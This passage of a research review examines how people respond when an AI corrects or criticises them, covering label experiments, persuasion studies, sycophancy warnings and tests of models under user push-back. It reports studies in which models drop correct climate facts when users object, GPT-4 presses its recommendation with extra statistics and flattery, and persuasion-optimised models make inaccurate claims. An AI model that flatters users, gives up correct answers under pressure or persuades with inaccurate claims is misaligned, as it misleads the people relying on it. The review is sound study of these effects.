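| Had AI write it and changed nothing | 4.43 | 3.66 | 3.23 |

People were significantly less willing to correct their mistake, and significantly less motivated, after an unedited AI review than after either kind of review the supervisor had written. On both measures, the AI review that the supervisor had checked did not differ significantly from any of the other three, and the two supervisor-written reviews did not differ significantly from each other.

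The source accounted for 14% of the variation in willingness to correct the mistake (an eta squared of 0.14) and 13% of the variation in motivation. Only 64% of participants correctly recalled how the supervisor had produced the review, and the effects were generally larger among those who did. Marót and colleagues caution that the effects may be smaller in a real workplace, because the experiment drew so much attention to the source.

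Participants may also have been reacting to the supervisor more than to the AI. A supervisor who forwards an AI's review unchanged may look lazy or uninterested. In the other experiments on negative verdicts, the AI was the company's official assessor, so no manager seemed to be neglecting their duty. The review's source also explained more of the variation in the expected effect on the relationship with the supervisor (21%) than in willingness to correct the mistake.

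The type of work could also partly explain the result. The review criticised how people communicated, which is subjective, and Wang and colleagues also found that human criticism was more motivating on subjective tasks. But their gaps on those tasks were at most half a point, compared with 1.6 points for willingness and 1.1 for motivation in the Hungarian experiment.

### Doing better work

People who say they want to improve may not improve. Tong and colleagues measured actual job performance in an experiment with 265 employees, which a large financial services company ran before ChatGPT existed. The company randomly chose whether an AI or a manager produced each employee's feedback, and separately whether to tell the employee it came from an AI or a manager. Some employees were therefore told that a manager's feedback came from an AI, or the reverse.

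Employees who got feedback generated by AI performed 12.9% better than those who got feedback from managers. The AI found more mistakes and gave more recommendations for correcting each one. But employees who were told that their feedback came from AI performed 5.4% worse than those told it came from a manager. If the two effects combine, openly using AI would still improve performance by about 7% compared with openly using managers.

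The AI label caused the 5.4% loss in job performance, but employees didn't necessarily discount the corrections. Those who saw the label trusted the quality of the feedback less, which could have led them to ignore it. They also worried more about losing their jobs to AI, which could have made them put in less effort even if they accepted every correction. The label did less harm among employees who had been with the company longer. Tong and colleagues suggest this is because they have more contacts and support there.

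Wang and colleagues adapted the scenario for their first experiment from this study, but the AI label had the opposite effect. They asked 128 people to imagine being call-centre sales representatives who performed below their department's average. Those who got this verdict from an AI reported more motivation to improve than those who got it from a manager (5.49 compared with 4.94). The label may have done no harm because the participants had no real job to lose to an AI. The experiment also measured only stated motivation, whereas Tong and colleagues measured performance.

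The newer studies focus on bad news, whereas Tong and colleagues' main figures cover feedback in general. It now seems AI can have an advantage when the news is bad, depending on the task and what researchers measure. But most of the newer evidence consists of ratings, often of imagined events, so it can't overturn the 5.4% loss in real work.

One of Choi and Chao's experiments measured performance, though only in a simple game. The 218 students clicked on as many dots as they could in a fixed time. After a practice round, either an AI or a research assistant supposedly judged their performance, and everyone had to do five more practice rounds before the final round. Students rated the AI as fairer, and those who thought their judge was fairer scored higher in the final round.

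This is another indirect effect, so it doesn't show that the AI group scored higher overall. The students rated fairness only after the final round, so a good score may have made the judge seem fairer. Since the verdict contained no advice, they could do the extra practice without deciding whether the judge was right.

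## Why might the same words count for less, or more, from a machine?

At work, an AI label made harsh verdicts seem fairer in some experiments and lowered employees' performance in another. The label may set off several reactions at once, some making people more willing to accept a correction and others less. Its net effect would depend on the balance of these reactions, so it could change direction between settings. The table lists the main reactions researchers have proposed and what else should be true if each one matters.

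| Reaction to the AI label | Effect on corrections | What else should be true |
|---|---|---|
| Less face threat | More acceptance | Criticism from AI hurts people's pride less |
| Less reactance | More acceptance | People feel less pressure from AI |
| Machine heuristic | More acceptance | People who see machines as objective move furthest |
| Less urge to argue back | More acceptance | The advantage disappears when nobody can reply |
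| Doubt that AI understands | Less acceptance | The discount is largest on personal matters |
| Suspicion of bias | Less acceptance | A warning about bias weakens the correction |
| Dismissal as "just a machine" | Less acceptance | People put little effort into the exchange |

### The urge to argue back

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung on how people behave when an AI disagrees with them. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. They believed their partner was either an AI chatbot or another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies. The researchers had told it to argue the opposite of each person's initial position.

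People argued back less and were persuaded more when they thought their partner was an AI. They expressed less open disagreement, used fewer negations and words like "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position.

Tomaino and Jung think people argue less with AI because they enjoy changing someone's mind, so they see little point in arguing with a partner who can't be persuaded. In pilot studies, people rated AI as less persuadable than humans. Many said that an AI can't hold an opinion, or that its position is hard-coded. Arguing also strengthens a person's existing view. Someone defending morning workouts, for example, might reply that it is easier to get motivated early in the day, and then has one more reason to favor them. People who don't argue back don't come up with these extra reasons.

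The researchers tested this explanation in three ways. When they told participants that the AI could be persuaded, participants argued more and the AI label's advantage shrank. The same happened when they gave participants the goal of persuading their partner. When participants received a message they couldn't answer, the AI label lost its advantage.

These tests are better evidence than a correlation between arguing less and being persuaded more, because the researchers changed the supposed cause. Each result has other possible explanations. For instance, an AI that people can talk out of its position may seem less authoritative, which could make it less persuasive even if nobody argued more. But the urge to argue back explains all three results, while each test would need a different alternative explanation.

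It is less clear that people really changed their minds. Someone bored by a chat about exercise might stop arguing and report more agreement just to finish, and might feel less rude doing so with a machine. That would also explain why the advantage disappeared with one-way messages, though not why people argued more after learning that the AI could be persuaded. Tomaino describes the direction of these effects but not their size, so it is hard to say whether they could offset a discount as large as the one on COVID-19 conspiracies.

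Other research supports the idea that people think AI is hard to persuade. Huang, Suri and Sénécal's *Negotiating Dissatisfactory Outcomes* (2025) reports three experiments in which customers who received an unfavourable decision from an AI were more likely to turn to a human to change it than customers who received one from a person. The customers thought a human would be more open to persuasion. People may therefore save their objections for someone who might listen, which would be another explanation for the finding that AI verdicts at work seem more acceptable.

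The belief that AI can't be persuaded is only partly right. *To Be or Not to Be Persuaded* (2026) summarises experiments in which language models changed how far they agreed with a claim when someone argued against them, and shifted further as the conversation went on. But MIT Sloan describes a study of Boston Consulting Group employees in which a language model defended its original answer harder the more they challenged it. If users learn from experience that chatbots often change their answers when challenged, they may argue with chatbots more, and the advantage that Tomaino and Jung found could fade.

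Their theory also implies that allowing replies should hurt a human persuader more than an AI, because people argue back mainly when the persuader is human. Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, reports that conversations with an AI about politics were no more persuasive than a single basic argument. This fits the theory's prediction for AI but does not test its prediction for humans.

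*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* found that people who thought their debate opponent was an AI had 37% higher odds (confidence interval 3% to 83%) of moving towards the opponent's view than people who thought their opponent was human. But people made this guess after the debate, so those who had been persuaded may have been more inclined to guess that their opponent was an AI.

### Does an AI critic feel less threatening?

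*Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs* tested several of these mechanisms together. Ballot and colleagues expected the AI label to make the correction more persuasive by reducing reactance and face threat and by making Claude seem more neutral. Earlier research gave some support for this, finding that people show less reactance to sources with fewer human characteristics and worry less about being judged by a computer.

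After the debate about COVID-19, participants answered questions about their partner and their own reactions. To measure reactance, for example, the researchers asked whether the partner had tried to force an opinion on them. The table compares the answers under the two labels, in standard deviations.

| Measure | AI label compared with human label | What the researchers expected |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's neutrality | 0.52 lower | Higher |
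| Threat to freedom | 0.26 higher | Lower |
| Threat to self-image | 0.24 higher | Lower |
| Arguing against the replies in one's head | 0.20 higher (not significant) | Lower |
| Feeling of competition | 0.06 higher (not significant) | Lower |

None of the differences was in the expected direction. The results count against the idea that people always find it less threatening when an AI corrects them. They also seem to conflict with Tomaino and Jung's finding that people argue less with AI, but Tomaino and Jung analysed what people wrote, while Ballot and colleagues asked whether people had thought of ways they disagreed. The two findings could both be right, since people can object silently to a machine they don't think is worth answering.

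Claude's tone may have contributed to the sense of threat. Rewriting the replies to sound more human made them less polite and less conflict-averse, and people may have found bluntness more offensive from a machine because they didn't expect it. Ballot and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the discount, because Boissin and colleagues found that the effect of the label did not depend on tone.

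The measure of face threat was also imperfect. The researchers adapted it from a scale for threats to people's social identity, and one item was about whether the replies made participants feel less unique as a person. An AI could score badly on that item without embarrassing anyone.

In the workplace experiments by Li and colleagues, employees felt less ashamed when AI criticized them than when a leader did. A leader's low opinion can damage someone's career, whereas the supposed trainees and journalist in the COVID-19 experiment were strangers. The advantage of AI may therefore depend on how much people care what the human critic thinks of them. An experiment could test this by comparing reactions to criticism from an AI, a stranger, and a boss.

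### Neutrality and the problem of timing

Ballot and colleagues used a *mediation analysis* to investigate why the human label worked better. This method estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Participants rated the supposed human as 0.68 points more neutral on a seven-point scale, and each extra point of neutrality went with a 5.65-point fall in confidence in the conspiracy theory. Multiplying the two gives 3.9 points (confidence interval 2.1 to 5.9), or about two-thirds of the 5.9-point gap between the labels. The two kinds of threat explained no detectable part of the gap.

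This seems to show that people resisted the AI because they thought it was biased. But they rated its neutrality after the debate, so their ratings may partly reflect whether it had convinced them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 100 people change their minds under the human label and 30 of 100 under the AI label, for reasons unrelated to neutrality. Everyone who changed their mind then rates their partner's neutrality as 6 out of 7, and everyone else rates it as 4. The average rating would be 5.0 for the human and 4.6 for the AI. A mediation analysis would attribute the whole effect of the label to perceived neutrality, even though perceived neutrality had caused none of it.

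This problem probably doesn't explain all of the difference in neutrality ratings. The label changed those ratings by 0.52 standard deviations but belief by only 0.30. If people had rated their partner's neutrality only by how much it had persuaded them, the difference in ratings could have been at most 0.30, and would have been closer to 0.1 because ratings and belief were only loosely related. So the AI label probably did make Claude seem less neutral.

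We can be much less certain that seeming less neutral made Claude less persuasive. Random assignment shows that the label caused differences between the groups, but participants' perceptions of their partner's neutrality were not randomly assigned. Something else, such as general irritability, could have made some people both harder to persuade and more likely to call their partner biased. Excluding participants who doubted the human label may also have removed some who would have rated the supposed human as least neutral.

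The evidence for the machine heuristic has the same problem. In the AI-labelled group, people who thought AI was better than humans at discussing their beliefs changed their minds more (a correlation of 0.33). But they too gave their opinion of AI after the debate, so a good argument from Claude could have improved it. Goel and colleagues found no sign that the ChatGPT label worked better on people who saw AI as neutral and well informed.

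### When suspicion comes first

DiGiuseppe and Robison avoided the timing problem by warning randomly chosen people about ChatGPT's bias *before* it challenged their economic misconceptions. Even without the added material about Sam Altman, the warning weakened the correction by 23%, close to the 28% for the strongest version. Suspicion of bias can therefore make people less willing to accept a correction, which makes the neutrality explanation for the COVID-19 discount more plausible.

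Another group read a more general warning, that AI systems can be biased and that people should treat them as "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth". This warning reduced ChatGPT's effect by only about 2%, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Apparently, people were less willing to listen because they thought the AI was on the other side, not because they had read that AI can be biased. There was also no evidence that the effect of the partisan warnings depended on how much people already trusted AI.

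These results also suggest that an AI label alone doesn't usually make Americans suspect political bias. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's data, collected in December 2025 and January 2026, most people who saw no warning did not have strong views about ChatGPT's politics. An AI label could still raise other suspicions in a debate about vaccines, for example that a technology company or the medical establishment controls the chatbot's answers.

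People may see AI as less biased than a human opponent. In four preregistered experiments with 2,061 people, Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (*Receptive to AI*, 2025) found that people were more receptive to messages that contradicted their views on divisive issues when they thought an AI had written them. Participants saw the AI as better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. In an article from Stanford (2025), Tormala explains that when a person tries to convince us of something, "we often don't want to hear it", especially if that person is on the other side. Being receptive to a message makes people easier to persuade, but it doesn't necessarily change their minds.

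### Is it easy to dismiss "just a machine"?

There is not much evidence that people dismiss corrections because they come from a machine. If they did, we would expect them to put little effort into the conversation and hardly change their minds. DiGiuseppe and Robison thought people might use the warning as an excuse to ignore ChatGPT's arguments, but the strongest warning made people argue more. The AI label led to slightly simpler language in the experiment by Boissin and colleagues and to less arguing in Tomaino and Jung's, but it did not make people detectably harder to persuade in either.

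Ballot and colleagues also asked the AI-labelled group whether the chatbot seemed to act intentionally, for example whether it could have chosen to respond differently. The answers were almost unrelated to how much people changed their minds (a correlation of 0.02), so those who saw the chatbot as a mere tool did not seem to dismiss its arguments more easily.

Seeing AI as a tool may still affect which messages people accept. *Artificial Intelligence and Persuasion*, a set of experiments with 1,668 people, starts from the idea that people think artificial agents have no goals of their own. This leads them to focus on how an AI does something rather than why, which affects whether they comply with its messages. People might therefore listen when an AI tells them how to fix their code but not when it tells them why they should apologise to a friend. Cheng and colleagues' experiment on personal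 disputes does not support this, since the AI label did not significantly change people's willingness to make amends.

### Does AI need to seem human?

People may also reject an AI's correction because they think the AI doesn't understand their situation. In the Michigan study, people whose choices the AI challenged were more likely to call it machine-like and bad at understanding emotions. But they made those judgements after the challenge, so they may have decided that it didn't understand them *because* it disagreed.

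Making an AI seem more human may not make people listen to it more, as it should if a lack of human understanding were the main problem. Sidney Scott-Sharoni tested something close to this in the four experiments that Georgia Tech describes, and expected people to listen more to agents they liked. In the first, on trivia questions, people rated how human-like the AI was. The second, on moral judgements, compared a human-like voice agent with a robotic one. In both, people followed the more human-like agents less.

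The third experiment used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. People playing against a human-like agent became less cooperative over time, while those playing against a robotic one did not change. Scott-Sharoni had predicted that people would retaliate more against the human-like agent when it failed to cooperate. In the fourth experiment, a self-driving car simulation, people did not consistently obey either kind of agent.

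Scott-Sharoni attributes the pattern to a tendency to see machines as more objective than people, much like the machine heuristic. But the trivia experiment has a simpler explanation. If people rated the agent after seeing its answers, those who thought them wrong may have called the agent human-like because they associate mistakes with humans. The moral experiment is more convincing because it compared two different agents.

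These experiments tested only AI agents, so the results don't show that people would follow a robotic AI more than they would follow a person. An AI that imitates a person may seem fake in a way that an actual person doesn't. The imitation also doesn't always matter. In Cheng and colleagues' study of personal disputes, a friendlier tone made no significant difference to how people responded to criticism.

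McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes another experiment, in which Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar had 477 people try an AI health assistant that gave them false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. A more conversational AI weakened people's belief that machines lack human intuition and judgement, and they found its information more credible.

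This seems to contradict the Georgia Tech findings, but the participants were assessing information rather than deciding whether to give up their own answers. A conversational AI also tailors its reply to the question, which can make it seem competent without making it seem human. No experiment on correcting people's mistakes has yet varied these features separately.

Doubts about a machine's sincerity may not change how people take its criticism much. Dunn (2026) reports in *U-M study finds people trust AI hostility more than positivity* that people are more likely to find an AI-written message insincere when it is positive than when it is negative. Someone may think an AI's praise is empty because the AI has no feelings, but it doesn't need feelings to point out a mistake.

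### Why do the experiments disagree?

The table compares label experiments in which a message or partner contradicted people's views or tried to persuade them. It also shows how each study described the human source, because the label effect depends on both the AI and the human it is compared with.

| Experiment | Subject | Supposed human | Could people reply? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomaino and Jung | Everyday opinions | Another participant | Yes | AI label more persuasive |
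| Lu and colleagues | Divisive issues | A person | No | People more receptive under AI label |
| Boissin and colleagues | Conspiracy theories and other unwarranted beliefs | "Expert" | Yes | No significant difference |
| Gallegos and colleagues | Little-discussed policies | Policy expert | No | No significant difference |
| Ballot and colleagues | COVID-19 conspiracies | Journalist, student or trainee | Yes | Human label more persuasive |

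*The chance to reply* is the only proposed explanation that researchers have tested directly. When Tomaino and Jung removed it, the AI label lost its advantage. This fits the results for one-way policy messages and the research reviewed in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, in which people preferred human-written health messages once they knew who had written them. But it can't explain why the AI label helped in conversations about exercise and hurt in conversations about COVID-19, since people could reply in both, or why Lu and colleagues found people more receptive to AI in one-way messages.

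*The topic and its personal stakes* might explain that difference. People who care deeply about a belief may defend it even against a machine they think they can't persuade, so the AI would lose the advantage it has in casual conversations. This could explain why the advantage disappears, but people would discount AI only if they also had some reason to prefer the human. Ballot and colleagues suggest that the reason is growing caution about AI, and that this caution matters more when the personal stakes are higher.

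Nobody has tested this by randomly varying both the label and how much the belief matters to people. An experiment could recruit people who hold both health and non-health conspiracy beliefs, then randomly assign which belief they discuss and which label they see. If the label effect were 5.9 points for health beliefs and zero for the others, the experiment would need roughly 350 people in each of its four groups for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This assumes responses vary about as much as in the COVID-19 experiment.

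The effect of *the date* is even harder to assess. Goel asked in Tech Policy Press in 2025 whether changes in public trust would affect AI's ability to persuade. Ballot and colleagues collected their data after Boissin and colleagues, but the two studies also differed in subject and in the supposed human, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of time. To do that, researchers would have to repeat a label experiment at intervals with the same topics and wording.

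The experiments may also disagree because the supposed human differed. In Tomaino and Jung's experiments, it was another participant who took the opposite side, and so looked like an opponent. In Ballot and colleagues', it was a trainee practising difficult conversations, who seems to have little reason to be biased. An AI might seem more neutral than the opponent but less neutral than the trainee. It would then be more persuasive than the human in the first case and less persuasive in the second, even if people thought the same of AI in both.

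Goel and colleagues came closest to testing whether people resist human opponents and see AI as neutral. If so, their ChatGPT label should have been more persuasive than their fellow-respondent label, but the difference was not significant. Their expert label was significantly more persuasive than the fellow-respondent label, so it matters who the human is. A better test would compare an AI with two otherwise identical humans, one who openly holds the opposing view and one who has no stake in the argument.

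## How should an AI correct people who may dismiss it?

Developers should aim for users to accept an AI's corrections when they are right and reject them when they are wrong, since people have good reason to discount an adviser that makes mistakes. Making the AI more persuasive to users who dismiss its corrections would be a safe goal only if the AI were always right.

Methods that make an AI more persuasive can also make it less accurate. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue for assigned positions on 707 political issues, in conversations with 76,977 British adults. Telling a model to rely on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be as persuasive as it could. But under that instruction, only 62% of the factual claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were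 accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimate that an AI combining the most persuasive methods would make inaccurate claims 30% of the time, compared with an average of 16%.

As a rough example, suppose an AI makes 100 corrections, 78 of them right, and people accept half of the right ones and half of the wrong ones. They drop 39 false beliefs and adopt 11 new ones. If the AI becomes 27% more persuasive but only 62 of its corrections are right, people still drop about 39 false beliefs but adopt about 24 new ones. This example exaggerates the harm because it treats every false claim as a false correction, and a correction can reach the right conclusion while getting a few details wrong.

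An AI doesn't have to be less accurate to be persuasive, because false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Training some models on examples of successful conversations made their claims about 5 percentage points more accurate, with no detectable change in persuasiveness. The researchers also told every model which side to argue, whereas an AI that corrects people can base its conclusion on the evidence.

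This aim makes sense only for questions that have a right answer. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) found that language models steer their advice towards their own opinions, most strongly on moral questions. On public policy, some models amplified the user's view, Grok 4.6 overrode it, and others tended to give no verdict. If an AI presents its opinion as a correction on a question without a right answer, people are right to discount it.

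### An AI that sometimes stays silent

People may stop listening to an AI that comments on everything they do. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people listen more to an AI that sometimes offers no advice. The 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Each decision had four or five options, two of them good. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's message and could then change their choice.

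One group received advice on every decision. The other group read that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and twice saw the message "No advice available." On the last two decisions, the AI gave everyone advice, always recommending a good option that the participant had not chosen. The table shows how often people switched to that option.

| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes stayed silent |
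|---|---|---|
| Highest self-rated financial skill (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The effect of silence differed significantly between the two groups, although the fall among the less confident majority was not significant on its own. The majority was about three times as large as the other group, so the two changes roughly cancel out across the whole sample. A developer who looked only at the average would conclude that silence made no difference.

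The AI's occasional silence seems to have worked more by keeping confident people from becoming less receptive to its advice than by making them more receptive. Among confident people whose first choice was poor, acceptance fell from 57% to 41% during the experiment when the AI always advised, though this fall was not quite statistically significant. When the AI sometimes stayed silent, acceptance went from 61% to 67%. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that weighing each piece of advice is tiring, and confident participants did report less mental effort when the AI was sometimes silent. But the researchers estimate that this reduced effort accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points.

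The AI that always advised may also have been unusually annoying. In the two cases where the AI that sometimes stayed silent gave no advice, the always-advising AI recommended the other good option, even to people who had already chosen well. Confident participants who had seen more of these disagreements were no less accepting of advice later. This counts against annoyance as the explanation, but there were too few such participants for a strong test.

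The experiment shows that silence can increase acceptance, but not that it helps people tell right corrections from wrong ones, because the AI's advice was always sound and the researchers chose its silences at random. A real system could stay silent when it was unsure, which would also make its remaining advice more accurate. But people in Cheng and colleagues' study of personal disputes often took a neutral reply as approval, so an AI could reasonably ignore a harmless slip but not a dangerous mistake.

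### More facts, less emphasis

An AI's wording matters when it corrects someone. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, 304 Americans judged factual claims and opinions before and after reading an AI's answer. The answers were either short, with one key fact and one source, or detailed, with at least two of each and statistics. Their tone was hedged ("I'm not sure"), neutral or emphatic ("undoubtedly").

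Compared with a short, hedged answer, adding detail multiplied the odds of people switching sides by about 2.4, and a neutral tone by about 2.1. An emphatic tone had no significant effect on those odds. On a 100-point scale of belief, detail moved people a further 3.7 points towards the AI's position, a neutral tone 5.8 and an emphatic tone 3.4. The analysis compared each tone only with hedging, so it doesn't establish that neutral wording works better than emphatic wording.

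Detail makes an AI more persuasive even when its position is arbitrary. On factual claims, where the AI was always right, participants' share of correct answers rose from 63% to 80%. On opinions, where the AI took the participant's side half the time and the opposite side half the time, agreement with the AI rose almost as much, from 50% to 65%.

An AI could help people judge which of its corrections to accept by hedging only when it is unsure. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* cites earlier research in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" made people less likely to rely on an AI's wrong suggestions. Hedging every correction to be polite would also make people less likely to accept the ones that are right.

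### Warning people about flattery

Another approach is to tell users that chatbots tend to agree with them. Lawmakers in California and New York have considered requiring warnings on some chatbots. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested such warnings on 2,610 people. Each person discussed a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o instructed to take their side.

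One group of participants saw no label, and a second saw a banner stating only that the chatbot was an AI. A third group read that the chatbot might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and a fourth also read that this can harm relationships and well-being. The plain AI notice had no detectable effect, perhaps because people already knew they were talking to an AI.

Both warnings about flattery made people trust the chatbot less, see it as less objective and feel less inclined to use it again. But neither significantly changed how strongly people felt they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the relationship. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings may give a false sense of protection.

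The contrast between perceptions of the chatbot and its influence is less clear than the paper's title suggests. The stronger warning lowered ratings of the chatbot's objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations and people's sense of being in the right by 0.09. The effects are similar in size, but only the first was statistically significant. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect below 0.15 would be too small to matter, but the confidence interval for the second extends to a reduction of 0.20, so the study doesn't rule out an effect large enough to matter.

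In the earlier experiment by Cheng and colleagues, talking to a flattering AI instead of a critical one raised people's sense of being in the right by roughly 0.6 standard deviations. The stronger warning might therefore remove up to a third of that effect, though the best estimate is about a seventh. There is firmer evidence that the warning doesn't make people more willing to repair the relationship, since the estimate was close to zero and the confidence interval ruled out an improvement of more than 0.09.

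Warning people that a chatbot tends to flatter might make its criticism more convincing. If people know that it agrees too easily, they should infer that it has a strong reason when it disagrees. This is a conjecture, because every participant talked to a chatbot that took their side.

### When the user objects

People often argue when a chatbot tells them they are wrong, and how it responds may matter as much as the original correction. In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London published a report on how well language models handle climate science. *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* (Heath, 2026) reports that models explained established facts correctly 88% to 96% of the time, depending on the test.

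The researchers then challenged answers that 15 models had got right. *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (Das, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points, and that about eight in ten concessions came at the first sign of disagreement. The models therefore gave up roughly a quarter of their correct answers as soon as someone objected.

Users who cite evidence may be especially hard for a model to answer. *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* (Kitson, 2026) reports that even the strongest models were only 75% accurate on average when judging whether new information supported or contradicted established findings. A model that can give the right answer may still fail to identify a user's evidence as irrelevant or invented.

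The report is not a reliable guide to any particular chatbot, because it names only two of its 15 models and gives no separate results for them, as Illingworth (2026) points out in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*. Illingworth applied similar pressure to three popular chatbots in 27 conversations about false climate claims. None changed its answer at the first objection, and Claude and Gemini began every reply by repeating that the claim was false. The free version of ChatGPT stopped saying the claim was false in five of its nine conversations, four of them after Illingworth claimed to be a climate scientist. The test is tiny, but it suggests that chatbots differ a lot in how they respond to pressure.

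Larger tests also find that how much models yield varies by model and question. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that asking "Are you sure?", which adds no new information, changed 4% to 11% of models' answers. Confidently asserting something false changed 15% to 34%.

*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) analysed 103,939 replies and found that models yielded mainly when they couldn't easily check the user's claim. How often they yielded varied far more with the type of task than with the model, and hardly at all with the user's tactics. Models that could reliably solve a problem rarely gave up the right answer. Many concessions may therefore come more from a model's inability to solve the problem reliably than from sycophancy.

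The opposite failure is to defend an answer whatever the user says. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes the study in which Kate Kellogg and colleagues followed 72 Boston Consulting Group employees as they used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. When the consultants questioned its recommendation, GPT-4 produced more statistics to support it. If they persisted, it apologised and flattered them without changing its conclusion.

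GPT-4 is now an old model, and the study did not compare it with a stubborn human colleague. But newer work has found both failures. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested models with five rounds of increasingly sceptical messages about climate science. Over those rounds, a Mistral model that had barely reacted to a single message began to assert its position more strongly, while a Qwen model weakened its position the most.

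An AI that accepts every objection or rejects every objection undermines its corrections, because users can't tell from its response whether a correction was right. Suppose an AI's corrections are right 80% of the time and a user objects to one of them. The table shows the probability that the correction is right, given the AI's response, under three invented patterns of behaviour.

| How the AI responds to objections | Chance it was right if it holds firm | Chance it was right if it gives in |
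|---|---|---|
| Gives in a third of the time, whether right or wrong | 80% | 80% |
| Always holds firm | 80% | It never gives in |
| Holds firm 95% of the time when right and 20% when wrong | 95% | 20% |

Objecting is a useful test only with the third AI, because the user has good reason to believe the corrections it stands by and not the ones it drops. Users with experience of such an AI could sensibly dismiss fewer of its corrections.

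When an AI gives in to a user who is wrong, the user may become surer of the mistake, since agreement from an AI tends to raise people's confidence. If the AI instead keeps insisting on its answer, the user may accept it out of exhaustion even when it is wrong, or learn to ignore the AI altogether.

Letting a model reason before it answers, or instructing it to avoid sycophancy, can make it more accurate when users are wrong. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, two models that answered without reasoning first adopted users' wrong answers to difficult puzzles 19.2% and 12.5% of the time. With maximum reasoning, both rates fell to zero. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) found that instructing a Qwen model to avoid sycophancy raised its accuracy by up to 7.2 percentage points when users stated a false belief. These results don't show whether people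 believe the more accurate replies.

### Do developers measure what users believe?

In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users complained that it had become too agreeable, as Oxford's student newspaper Cherwell (2026) reports. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback, the danger Cheng and colleagues warn about. In their published guidelines, OpenAI and Anthropic both tell their models to be honest with users and not flatter them, but developers still need a way to find out whether the models do this.

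Cherwell also describes Oxford Internet Institute research in which training models to be warmer made them less accurate, while training them in the same way to be colder did not. The researchers warn that a model can pass standard checks and still give people wrong information in real conversations. Warmth is therefore a doubtful way to make criticism easier to accept, especially since a friendlier tone made no significant difference to how people responded in the personal disputes.

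The tests of yielding described above measure only what the model writes. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, for example, tested every model with the same 200 questions and 13 kinds of pressure, and used two language models to grade the replies. This makes it easy to compare many models under identical conditions, but a model could get a perfect score by repeating the right answer without convincing anyone. Users' ratings don't reliably show whether they were convinced either, because people often rate an adviser poorly and still follow its advice.

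A better test would give people both right and wrong corrections and compare how often they accept each kind. The difference would show whether they can tell right corrections from wrong ones. In the quiz experiment, the difference was about 19 percentage points for Claude (41% for right corrections and 22% for wrong ones) and 15 points for the paid human persuaders.

A developer could run this test on each new version of a model. If a new version raised acceptance of right corrections from 41% to 50% but of wrong ones from 22% to 35%, it would be more persuasive, but people would be worse at telling right corrections from wrong ones. The developer would also need to test beliefs that people want to keep, because few people care about a quiz answer.

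### A user who is wrong about a medicine

Suppose a man with flu takes two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day and drinks a powdered flu remedy in between. He tells a chatbot that this is safe because the tablets and the powder are different medicines. Many flu powders also contain paracetamol, and his tablets already add up to 4,000 mg a day, the usual maximum for adults. Too much paracetamol can damage the liver. Correcting him would be unwelcome because the powder makes him feel better.

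The table sets out a possible reply and marks each part as tested or conjectural. "Tested" means an experiment has measured how something similar affects people, though never in exactly this situation.

| Part of the reply | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| State first that the combination may be unsafe | Conjectural | People who misread an AI's position often moved the wrong way, but no experiment varied how clearly it was stated |
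| Give the arithmetic: eight tablets already reach 4,000 mg | Tested | More detail made people likelier to switch sides |
| Use a neutral tone | Tested | It changed more minds than hedging did |
| Point to the ingredients on the packet, not to medical authority | Tested for credibility only | AI lost credibility when it appealed to authority |
| Acknowledge that the different names make this an easy mistake | Conjectural | Two-sided vaccine messages worked slightly better, but they acknowledged worries, not mistakes |
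| Admit to not knowing which powder he has | Conjectural | Hedging can reduce reliance on wrong advice, but its effect when limited to one point is unknown |
| Let him ask questions | Tested | AI conversations about politics persuaded people 41% to 52% more than a single AI message |
| Ignore a misspelt brand name | Conjectural | Silence helped with confident people in financial decisions, but the researchers chose at random when to withhold advice |
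| Suggest that he check with a pharmacist | Conjectural | It gives him a second opinion, but its effect on belief is unknown |

The packet matters most in this example because the man can check it himself. If it lists paracetamol, he no longer has to trust the chatbot, and if it doesn't, he has good reason to reject that part of the correction. Few of the design changes researchers have tested give people such a direct way to tell right corrections from wrong ones.

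He might object that his sister is a nurse and takes both. The chatbot should then explain again that the risk depends on the total dose, and ask him to read out the ingredients. It should change its answer about the paracetamol if the packet shows that the powder contains none, but not because he repeats himself or mentions his sister's job. We don't know whether this would persuade him, because the tests of how models respond to pressure didn't measure what users believed afterwards.

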